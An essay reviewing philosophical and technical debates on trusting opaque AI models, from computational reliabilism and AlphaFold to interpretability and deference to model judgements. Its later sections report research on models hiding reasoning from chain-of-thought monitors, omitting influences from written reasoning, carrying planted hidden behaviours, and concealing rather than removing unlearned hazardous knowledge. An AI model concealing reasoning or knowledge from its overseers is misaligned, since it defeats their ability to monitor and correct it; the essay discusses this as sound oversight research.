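Durán concedes that indicators can conflict and that he has no complete answer about how to rank or weigh them. He says the weights depend on the context, the values at stake and the habits of the community that builds and uses the algorithm. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the view to teams made up of a person and an AI model. One of their several indicators is whether the team has outperformed both the person alone and the model alone in the past. They also treat reliability as a matter of degree and offer a checklist of what to report, such as whether performance stays stable after updates. The checklist helps people gather evidence, but a hospital with strong test results and sceptical doctors still has to decide which should count for more.

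The idea of a severe test suggests that an indicator should count in proportion to how much more often it accompanies reliable models than unreliable ones. Suppose 80% of reliable medical models and 70% of unreliable ones come from well-regarded teams. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so learning that a model comes from such a team would raise a 50% chance that it is reliable to only 53%. Passing a test at an outside hospital deserves far more weight, because a model relying on a shortcut would probably fail. This approach treats every indicator as evidence of reliability and gives up the idea that indicators confer it. The numbers will usually be guesses, but people can argue about them.

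Community acceptance looks weak by this standard if it means only that many people use a model. Epic's first sepsis model stayed in wide use for years after an outside test found that it performed poorly. Hospitals adopt software for many reasons, including price and convenience, so one would expect wide adoption whether or not a model works. Durán himself notes reports that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims about Watson. He replies that he means scientific debate, which he admits is not always successful. Such debate is a much better indicator than adoption, provided critics are free to examine the evidence and have something to gain by finding a fault. But it is still biased against models that discover something true and surprising, because it checks their outputs against accepted science.

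Even so, a community can notice things that test results leave out. Durán discusses a model by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger and rated those with asthma as low risk. This was statistically correct, but doctors resisted it. According to an analysis he cites, doctors tend to assume that such a model predicts how patients would do with the same baseline care, whereas the outcomes in the data reflected different care for different patients. Durán takes the case to show that good technical performance and good scientific practice are not enough, even together. The case can also be read as a competition between two claims. The data supported the claim that asthma patients do well when hospitals give them extra care, but gave no support to the claim a busy ward might have drawn from the model, that these patients can safely go without it. The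 doctors' resistance was valuable because they knew how the hospital had treated these patients.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, makes a more basic criticism in three parts. The first concerns how warrant passes from the indicators to the algorithm, and which properties could justify calling an algorithm reliable at all. Skilled engineers sometimes write bad software, and a lively scientific debate about a program doesn't improve its code. The second is that an artefact's internal, or "endogenous", features are indispensable to its reliability. A mercury thermometer works because of how mercury expands, whatever its maker's reputation. The third is that opacity about errors is a problem in its own right.

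If indicators are only evidence, much of this is less persuasive. Reliability can depend entirely on a thing's internal workings, even if people learn about it from outside. A car's brakes work because of their hydraulics, but a driver who knows nothing about hydraulics can have excellent evidence from inspections and crash statistics that they work. The trouble with errors is harder to answer. A mechanic can usually find the worn part when brakes fail and identify which other cars have it. With an opaque model, outside testers can estimate how often it will fail again, but they may not be able to tell why it failed or which other outputs share the fault.

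Critics also object that reliabilism in general seems to allow bootstrapping, in which someone uses only a source's own answers to establish its good record.

### Does understanding come back in?

Computational reliabilism is supposed to justify belief without anyone looking inside the algorithm. The scientific-practice indicator makes that doubtful, because finding out whether BenevolentAI builds in accepted knowledge about genes and drugs requires looking at what it contains. Durán uses BenevolentAI's knowledge graph twice. He first presents it as a way to make the system transparent, because it shows why the system favoured baricitinib over other drugs. Baricitinib inhibits two groups of proteins, one that helps the virus enter cells and another involved in inflammation, whereas some rival drugs inhibit only the first. Later he counts the same graph among the outside indicators that make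 the outputs better justified.

The two uses are not strictly inconsistent. Transparency, as defined, requires knowing how the model reached a particular output, while the indicator concerns only the knowledge people put into the design. An engineer may know which laws of physics a weather simulation uses without being able to follow any single forecast. Judging reliability by this indicator therefore still depends on understanding the design and the subject, though not on explaining each output.

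This helps least with large neural networks. Their designers choose the architecture and training data, but knowing those choices often reveals little about what a network has learned. Durán calls the scientific-practice indicator necessary for reliability, so a network that learned from raw data would seem to count as unreliable even if it is almost always right. Elsewhere he allows that people might be justified in believing the output of a purely data-driven system once the relevant community has assessed it, for example in clinical trials. But doctors who believe in a drug after a successful trial do so because of the trial, not because a system suggested the drug. His concession therefore doesn't cover the hard cases, in which nobody has checked the output.

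Durán therefore has to choose whether scientific practice is a requirement or only one kind of evidence. If it is only one kind of evidence, test results alone can justify belief in a purely data-driven model's results, and his view is a genuine development of Goldman's. If it is a requirement, a model could be right nearly every time and still fail to justify belief, so reliability is not enough. The first option fits his own definition better, but he would have to give up his main objection to data analysis that no theory supports.

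### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede argues that trusting opaque models is different from relying on other things people don't understand, such as instruments and other people.

Duede divides instruments by what produces the reading. In a Geiger counter, it is a physical process. A particle of radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas in an electric field, and that electron knocks others loose, producing a charge that the device detects. People can rely on such an instrument without a theory of how it works. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Duede argues that their trust was justified because they had good reason to believe that a continuous physical process linked the instrument to the thing observed. A neural network also runs on physical hardware, but its output depends on the function it has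 learned, and no law of nature guarantees that this function identifies tumours correctly.

Other instruments, such as computer simulations, rest on theory. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but scientists know which equations it solves, why they believe those equations, and when the method of solving them works. In principle, they could do the arithmetic of either a simulation or a neural network by hand, but Duede points out that they don't know which principles, if any, the network's arithmetic implements, or when those principles apply.

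Experts are different again, because their reliability depends on having good reasons. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof but knows that the mathematician is respected and that reviewers have checked the work. Duede calls these higher-order reasons, and holds that they are acceptable only because someone can evaluate a first-order reason, in this case the proof. He cites the philosopher John Hardwig's remark that the chain of appeals to authority "must end somewhere". Even if a neural network has reasons of some sort for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them, so a chain that leads to an opaque model doesn't end in a reason that someone can check.

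The argument about experts is persuasive, but the one about instruments is less so. Duede says that people can establish the limits of a telescope or thermometer by careful experiment, without theory. A network whose weights no longer change is also perfectly regular, so it seems that experiment could establish its limits too. The best reply is that mercury behaves smoothly, so a thermometer that is right at 20 and 30 degrees will be about right at 25. People have no comparable assurance about the scans that lie "between" two scans a network has read correctly, and it isn't obvious what "between" would mean. Because of this serious difference, networks need much more testing than thermometers, but trust in them may not need a new kind of justification.

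The third comparison is with medicine. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) draw on a 2019 paper by the philosopher Alex John London to argue that people often trust a treatment before anyone understands it. Doctors have used paracetamol for decades, though researchers still do not fully know how it relieves pain. People trust it because of clinical trials, regulators and the other institutions that bring drugs to them. London's supporters can argue that a model that reads scans should not have to meet a higher standard than a drug.

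The comparison with drugs defeats the claim that nobody may rely on something whose mechanism is unknown. Duede could answer that a drug is like an early telescope, because some physical process certainly links the tablet to the relief. But this process does little to justify the patient's trust, since an ineffective tablet would also set off physical processes in the body. Trials were needed to show that the drug works. Drugs do have two advantages over models. Paracetamol is the same molecule every year, while companies update their models and hospitals change their scanners and record-keeping. And a drug trial usually measures whether patients who get the drug do better than patients who don't, whereas many tests of medical models measure only whether the outputs match the labels. So the comparison supports trusting a model that has passed something like a drug trial, as long as the model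 hasn't changed since.

### AlphaFold and knowledge that nobody has

Trials of paracetamol establish the general claim that it tends to reduce pain and fever, but people often want to rely on a model's individual outputs. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova asks whether such outputs can be scientific knowledge. Her example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. By 2024 it had predicted more than 200 million structures. Experimenters had deposited only about 170,000 in the main public archive by 2020, so nearly all the predictions are untested. Researchers take these predictions from a database and build on them. For instance, they design molecules to fit a predicted shape, then test the molecules but not the shape.

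Zakharova sets out three claims that are each plausible but that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. Predictions that nobody has confirmed by observation are not scientific knowledge unless they are derivable from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it and no human has any way to get at it.

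The claims clash because scientists have no general principle for working out how a protein folds. If an untested AlphaFold prediction is knowledge, then by claim 2 it must derive from a principle that is also knowledge. The only candidate is whatever AlphaFold has learned, which claim 3 rules out.

Zakharova gives up the third claim. She adopts the philosopher Alexander Bird's idea that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a social enterprise and need not be in anyone's head. A reviewed textbook in a library contains knowledge even if nobody is thinking about its contents. On Bird's account, something counts as knowledge if it can be stated as a proposition, if mechanisms exist to filter out falsehoods, and if it feeds into further research or decisions. Zakharova argues that both AlphaFold's predictions and the folding principle it has implicitly learned meet these conditions.

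This has a serious drawback, because science would now "know" a principle that no scientist could state, test or teach, whereas people can at least read a textbook. Zakharova herself says it seems absurd to treat the contents of a sealed black box that fell from the sky as scientific knowledge, so she has to explain why a principle hidden inside a network is any better. She answers that AlphaFold learned from existing data and that science has absorbed its outputs, but both points support the predictions much more directly than they support the principle. She also has to assume that the network contains a principle. AlphaFold might instead rely on shortcuts that work well without reflecting how proteins fold in nature, a possibility she leaves for separate investigation. If it does, the predictions don't derive from anything suitable, and giving up claim 3 doesn't save the other two.

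Giving up claim 1 would mean that the predicted structures are not knowledge, though biologists treat them much as they treat structures found by experiment. Zakharova considers calling them "quasi-knowledge" but dismisses this as lip service, because quasi-knowledge would play the same role as knowledge. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues, whom she cites as sceptics, call the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that do not replace experiments. Calling them hypotheses does make a difference, because researchers have reason to check a hypothesis before relying on it for anything important.

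If we give up claim 2, we seem to have to count an oracle's reliable predictions as scientific knowledge. Zakharova imagines a "science guru" with a good record of predicting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If a good record turned predictions into scientific knowledge, she says, the guru ought to get the prize. She also compares AlphaFold's reliability with the odds in a lottery. Someone who holds one ticket in a million can be almost certain of losing, but does not *know* that the ticket will lose.

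Zakharova considers and rejects a weaker version of claim 2, on which unconfirmed predictions can be knowledge if they derive from either an accepted theory or enough data of the right kind, by methods that filter out falsehoods. This would exclude the guru's predictions, since nobody knows anything about his methods, and include AlphaFold's. Zakharova objects that it shows only that the outputs are reliable, which she had already granted, and that it leaves them resting on a principle that isn't knowledge. But this objection assumes that reliability of the right kind isn't enough, which is the point in dispute. The lottery comparison doesn't settle it either. A ticket-holder's confidence has no connection with the draw and would be the same if the ticket were about to win. AlphaFold's output depends on the protein's sequence, and a protein with a very different shape would usually have produced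 a different output. The weaker version seems the least demanding way out of the trilemma, and it doesn't require knowledge that is impossible to have.

Zakharova separately argues that computational reliabilism cannot handle AlphaFold, because when nobody has measured a protein's shape, there is nothing to validate the prediction against and no expert can judge it by eye. This is true of each new prediction, but researchers can still test the system on proteins whose structures experimenters have solved but not yet published. Generalizing from those proteins to untested ones raises the generality problem again.

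### Justifiable without being explainable

Babic and colleagues argue that people should ask whether good reasons support an algorithm's decision, whatever went on inside the model. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They compare their approach to that of appeals courts in the United States, which examine whether the reasons in a judgment are sound and usually do not consider what actually moved the trial judge. They conclude that a model that is both reliable and justifiable can be trusted even if nobody can explain it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the people it affects.

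Babic and colleagues give the example of a queue for kidney transplants. An algorithm has put 50 white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health. Tom, a Black patient in position 57, wants to know why. He needs a moral defence of the order, which might refer to medical need, the chance of success or the fairness of the procedure, though it is hard to see what a good defence would be in this case. A technical account of which inputs lowered his score would not answer his complaint. Babic and colleagues also describe a perfectly transparent allocation rule that people would trust less once they understood it, because it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

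These examples show that an explanation is not enough to make a decision acceptable, and that an acceptable decision may not need one. They do not show that people can do without explanations when they want to know whether an output is true. Justification in this sense is mainly ethical, and Babic and colleagues list reliability as a separate condition. Another of their cases is a model that predicts whether a patient will die within the next 3 to 12 months. Whether to tell the patient is a moral question, and good answers to it don't depend on how the network works. But a moral argument can't make the prediction correct, and only evidence that it is true counts in favour of believing it. A judge's ruling can be sound on its stated reasons whatever the judge was really thinking, because other lawyers can check those reasons against the law and the trial record. A bare forecast of death comes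 with no reasons to check, so the doctor has to depend on how reliable the model is for patients like this one. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) takes the opposite side from Babic and colleagues and argues for requiring explanations.

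## Would looking inside the model settle the matter?

Requiring AI models to be explainable is useful only if someone can produce the explanations and they are evidence for something people need to know. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, have recently become much more hopeful about producing explanations, but having more of them won't necessarily settle what they are evidence for.

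### Which inputs mattered

Many common methods produce **feature attributions**, which score each part of an input by how much it changed the output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map that highlights the influential patches. For a table of patient data, the popular method SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each input by the average change it makes to the output.

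Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 10% without her temperature or white-cell count, at 30% with the temperature alone, at 20% with the cell count alone, and at 60% with both. The scores, in percentage points, are

$$\text{temperature} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(30-10)+(60-20)\right] = 30, \qquad \text{cell count} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(20-10)+(60-30)\right] = 20.$$

The scores, 30 and 20, add up to the whole 50-point rise from 10% to 60%. But a doctor who saw only these scores would not learn that 20 of the 50 points appear only when the model has both measurements.

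Every usable explanation of a network leaves something out. Schuster and Boge point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) that the most faithful explanation is a complete description of the network, which is too complex for anyone to grasp. They also note that there is usually no ground truth to check an explanation against. Researchers can compare several methods, but all of them may agree and still be wrong, so Schuster and Boge want each method to first give consistent explanations of related cases. This requirement is sensible but weak, because a method that always highlighted the middle of the picture would meet it. Altering the input is a better check. If a saliency map highlights a patch, researchers can alter that patch and see whether the output changes more than it does when they alter a random one.

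### Neurons and circuits

Attributions relate inputs to outputs without describing the steps between them. Other researchers try to describe those steps. A neuron in a network is a unit that combines numbers from earlier units into a single number, its activation, and passes it on. A circuit is a group of connected units that carry out part of a computation.

For years, neurons seemed a hopeless place to start because many responded to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was **superposition**, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the network with these concepts separated, and studied that instead.

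In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be offshoots of one idea. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, makes the same point more generally, because researchers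 use several criteria for whether a unit has one meaning, and a unit can meet one but not another.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, used a different measure in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One example is a neuron that fires on texts about the writer of the fourth Gospel and on texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The texts seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the name "John" in both cases.

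A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts something. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave short descriptions of neurons to another model, which could then distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since even a description as loose as "American places" would do well for a neuron that fires only for Colorado. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate neurons word by word where they fired strongly, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neurons. The team concedes that some neurons do have unrelated roles.

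Even knowing exactly what every neuron represents would not explain an output. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these generally represent related concepts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a full account of a single step would probably get longer as models grow. Descriptions of neurons also leave out a language model's attention layers, which carry information from one part of a text to another.

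The findings may not apply to every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that single neurons in AlexNet, the network Wu and Zhang adapted to sort faces, gave less complete and less understandable explanations than combinations of neurons. AlexNet is much older than the language models in the recent studies, so both results could be right.

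Some researchers doubt that much has changed. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, just as a person can know most of the words in a language but have read almost none of its books.

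Two leading research groups have stopped making complete understanding their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

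### A faithful description of a reliable model

Suppose researchers could nevertheless show exactly how a model reached each output, as the transparency definition of justified belief requires. Many scientists would then want to treat the explanation as a discovery about the world. For example, if an accurate model of a disease relies on a certain gene, they would want to conclude that the gene plays a part in the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference fails even if the model and the explanation are both perfect.

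They call the true relation in nature *f*, for example the relation between what a chest X-ray shows and whether the patient is ill. The trained model *h\** approximates *f*, and the explanation *g\** approximates *h\**:

$$f \longleftarrow h^{*} \longleftarrow g^{*}$$

The model *h\** is reliable if its outputs match the outcomes in nature, and *g\** is faithful if it correctly describes *h\**. The scientist wants to conclude that *f* itself has the causes or mechanism that *g\** describes. But neither test uses information about the mechanism in nature, because reliability is checked only against nature's outcomes and faithfulness only against the model. However strict the tests become, they cannot distinguish a model that works as nature does from one that reaches the same answers in another way.

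Oh and Jin support this with cases in which the model agrees with nature over a wider and wider range. The first is a real case from 2021, in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the edges of the image and on the left and right markers. The maps were faithful, because when the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the outputs changed much more than when they swapped random patches of equal size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. But the maps highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy areas of lung. To recognise the markers as a shortcut, the researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look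 for.

Next, suppose a shortcut works in every population that anyone can test. Perhaps staff everywhere position sick patients differently for an X-ray. A network that relied on the positioning would make the same predictions as one that relied on the disease, so testing at another hospital would not distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but no such patient ever turns up. Researchers would have to create one by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone alike. Either way, they would be using knowledge about the disease or the ward that did not come from the model.

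Finally, Oh and Jin remove the shortcut and imagine two models that agree with nature on every possible input, only one of which has the same internal structure as the phenomenon. Suppose, for example, that a plant grows one new shoot in its first year, two in its second, and so on. One program finds the total after *n* years by adding 1 + 2 + 3 + … + *n*, and another calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both are right for every *n*, and a programmer could explain either one with complete accuracy. Only the program that adds works as the plant does, because nothing in the plant multiplies or halves. A botanist who took that program's explanation to describe the plant would be correct, but only by luck. A colleague who did the same with the other program would be wrong, despite equally good test results and an equally faithful explanation.

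Designers can build known causes into a model to try to make it work in the right way. Oh and Jin argue that the designers then supply the knowledge themselves, and that it constrains the model only in as much detail as they specify. For example, designers could force a network to estimate how much of the lung is diseased before it gives a diagnosis, but the network might still make that estimate by a method unlike anything in the body.

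The argument works, but it doesn't apply to most reliance on models. Oh and Jin agree with reliabilists that a good record can justify believing a model's *predictions* without an explanation of why they are correct. Someone who only wants to know how many shoots the plant will have can use either program. The positioning shortcut is more worrying for users, because the network would start to fail if hospitals changed how they position patients. So for someone who wants only a model's outputs, its internal structure matters mainly when new cases may differ from the tested ones, which is also when a track record gives the least support.

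### Is opacity the obstacle at all?

Oh and Jin draw on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to learning about the world through a model is link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Even a complete and readable account of Wu and Zhang's network would have taught nobody anything about crime, because no independent evidence connects face shape with criminality. Doctors do have independent evidence that pneumonia changes how lungs look on an X-ray, so even an opaque network that detects pneumonia has a plausible connection with the disease.

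Sullivan is right that transparency cannot replace this evidence, but opacity makes the evidence harder to collect. Researchers must know that the model uses a feature before they can check whether that feature is related to a disease. In the COVID-19 study, researchers knew to investigate the markers because of the saliency maps.

Sullivan also thinks that opaque models can provide "how-possibly" explanations, which describe what might cause a phenomenon rather than what does. Oh and Jin accept this defence of explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided scientists can assess them using prior theory, independent evidence or a feasible experiment. This condition is fairly easy to meet. The cost of testing is likely to be a bigger problem, because a large network may use thousands of features and a laboratory can test only a few.

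Chess avoids most of these difficulties. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had grandmasters learn concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles. Their performance on the puzzles improved, though it is hard to say how fully they understood the ideas. Chess players know the rules exactly and can test an idea on the board, whereas a biologist who extracts a concept from a network has to run an experiment to learn whether it corresponds to anything in a cell.

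### What inspection adds to a track record

Inspecting a model can help people choose better tests when they are deciding whether to rely on its unchecked outputs. In the earlier example of a hospital with a new network, the doctors had to guess which shortcuts the network might be using and whether those would fail elsewhere. Suppose a saliency map now suggests that the network relies on a marker in the corner of the scan. Such maps can be misleading, so the doctors put the chance that it relies on the marker at 50%, and they swap the markers between scans of sick and healthy patients. Suppose the network's diagnoses would stay the same with probability 0.95 if it ignored the marker and 0.05 if it relied on it. If the diagnoses do stay the same, the likelihood ratio is 19, and the chance that the network ignores the marker rises to 95%. This is much stronger evidence than a pass at another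 hospital gave in the earlier example, though it concerns only one shortcut.

If the verdicts change, the doctors can predict that the network will fail wherever the markers are different, and restrict its use before anyone is harmed. This partly answers Alvarado's complaint about opaque errors, because people who know the cause of one error can work out which other outputs are probably wrong for the same reason.

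An inspection that finds nothing wrong supports a model only if it would probably have found a fault had there been one. Researchers can estimate how likely an inspection is to find a fault by planting some. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that comparing the neurons of specially trained models with those of the originals helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. Trials like this supply the ground truth that explanations usually lack, although a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

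Shone and Dunlap also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such training lowers a model's score on questions about the subject, but most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The low scores accurately recorded the models' answers but were poor evidence that the knowledge was gone.

### When the model explains itself

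Language models can also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can support an answer in two ways. If it contains a good argument, a reader can check the argument and accept the conclusion, even if the model reached it by some other route. A faithful record of how the model reached the answer can also reveal shortcuts. OpenAI used GPT-5.2's chain of thought this way to detect a remembered answer in SWE-bench Verified.

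But the reasoning is also an output of the model, and it may be incomplete. Testers can check it by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the hint changes the answer, and then seeing whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A model that follows hints without mentioning them may be leaving out other influences too.

Recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee through their visible reasoning. These findings weaken inferences from what models leave out of their written reasoning, though they don't show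 that what the models write is false.

Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have solved a problem or remembered the answer, and that it never claims to remember an answer it worked out. If it admits to remembering in 60% of the cases where it did, then an explanation that doesn't mention memory lowers the chance that it remembered the answer from 50% to 29%. If it admits this in only 10% of those cases, the chance falls only to 47%. At either rate, an admission would make it certain that the model remembered the answer.

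For this reason, Lindsey considers it more urgent to develop monitoring tools that examine a model's activations directly. These tools could catch reasoning that never appears in the text. But they also need testing on cases where someone knows what the model was computing, and few such cases exist outside small or deliberately altered models.

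## When should people defer to a model's judgement?

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model usually cannot inspect its activations. She has its output, some evidence of the model's reliability, and her own assessment of the patient. When the output conflicts with her assessment, she has to decide how much her assessment should still count.

Philosophers have asked the same question about human experts, and *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys their answers. An **epistemic authority** for a person is a source in a substantially better position than that person to get at the truth in some domain. Someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, because the gap is too small. Authority is also relative to the person, so a model that reads photographs of skin might be an authority for a family doctor but not for a dermatologist.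 It can also lapse, as when a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The strongest view of what people owe an authority is the **preemption thesis**. Joseph Raz developed the idea mainly for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. On this view, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces the person's other reasons rather than adding to them.

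The main argument for the thesis is about track records. Suppose a model and a doctor each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. The model is right about 90 of them and the doctor about 80. If their errors are independent, one would expect these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 26 patients, and the model is right about 18 of them. If the doctor always adopts the model's verdict, she is right 90 times. If she overrides it at every disagreement, she is right 80 times, the same as without the model. If she overrides it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she can expect to be right 85 times. Raz concluded that people do as well as an authority only if they let its judgement preempt their own entirely.

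### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic counterexample to always deferring to a model in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. A sensible person would now disregard the prediction, because the equation leaves out broken legs, which are too rare to include.

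Suppose the doctor knows a decisive fact of this kind about 3 of the 100 patients, and the model is wrong about all three. If she overrides the model only for those three, she is right 93 times, which is better than deferring every time. But she also has to recognise which facts are decisive. Suppose she thinks she has a decisive fact in 10 of the 26 disagreements, but only the same three are genuine. If she overrides the model in all 10, she will probably be right about only one or two of the other seven. Her total then drops to about 89, slightly worse than if she had never overridden the model.

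People do seem to override statistical formulas too often because they think they have found an exception. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, defend a "Golden Rule" that formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as human experts who have the same evidence, and usually more reliably. Their best support is Grove and Meehl's 1996 review of 136 studies comparing the two. The formulas did clearly better in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the rest were roughly even. The experts rarely did better even though they often had information that the formulas lacked. The formulas were mostly simple, so the result doesn't depend on modern AI.

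Defenders of preemption have a reply to Meehl's case. As Jäger reports, Constantin and Grundmann hold that a question falls outside an authority's domain when a layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's for settling it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, someone who sees nothing in a clear sky may believe her own eyes. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority on the question when the person does see the comet, which is odd. The reply works better for models than for astronomers, because people can define a model's domain by its inputs. A model that receives only a scan is at most an authority on what the scan supports, not on whether the patient has the disease given the scan and everything else the doctor knows.

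### Replacing or weighing?

The rival to preemption is the **total evidence view**, on which an authority's verdict is one reason, perhaps a very weighty one, to be combined with the rest. The track-record argument is supposed to count against this view, but the numbers above don't support that. If the disease is as likely as not beforehand, and each party is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients, a doctor who weighs the two verdicts correctly gets

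$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%, \qquad P(\text{model right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.72}{0.74} \approx 97\%.$$

She sides with the model in every disagreement, as a preemptionist would, and is right 90 times out of 100. The argument rules out giving one's own opinion too much weight.

The views differ in how confident the doctor should be. A preemptionist who has set her own reasons aside is 90% confident about every patient. A doctor who weighs both verdicts knows that 26 of the cases are much more doubtful than the others. Those 26 include 8 of the model's 10 errors, and she could order a second test for them. This seems to me the best argument against preemption, at least as an account of what the evidence supports. Zagzebski says that replacing one's reasons need not mean ignoring them, but if the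 doctor's reasons can still lower her confidence, it is hard to see how the model's verdict has replaced them.

This depends on the doctor and the model making different mistakes. Suppose instead that she is wrong about the same ten patients as the model, and about ten more. Then they disagree only about the extra ten, and she is wrong about all of them. Her opinion adds nothing to the model's, so preemption is right.

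### Can a model be an authority?

Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that large language models can be "artificial epistemic authorities". The usual objection is that authorities must know or understand things, and that models have no beliefs. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald answers by revising the concept of authority, so that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough that one adopts the beliefs they suggest. Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines", whose outputs therefore cannot reliably indicate truth, and that the models cannot be held accountable. The first objection is about reliability, since a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people are right to believe its readings.

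Others would grant models less. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that high accuracy makes an AI system an expert, and say it has at most weak authority in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, think a system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it might be both an instrument and an expert. The label matters little to someone deciding whether to believe an output. If the model is much more reliable than she is on that kind of question, she has a strong reason to believe it.

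Opacity makes it harder to judge when to defer to a model. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) defines "AI preemptionism" as the view that a recognised artificial authority's output should replace the user's own reasons. It argues that the standard objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is an opaque model.

Users may defer uncritically to a successful model because they assume it has already taken their reasons into account. A doctor can ask a colleague, "Did you know this patient has had a lung removed?", but she can't check what an opaque model considered in the same way. A company can partly fix this by listing the model's inputs on one page, even if nobody understands how the model combines them. The doctor can then spot relevant facts that the model lacks. With a language model, she can also add the missing fact and see whether the answer changes.

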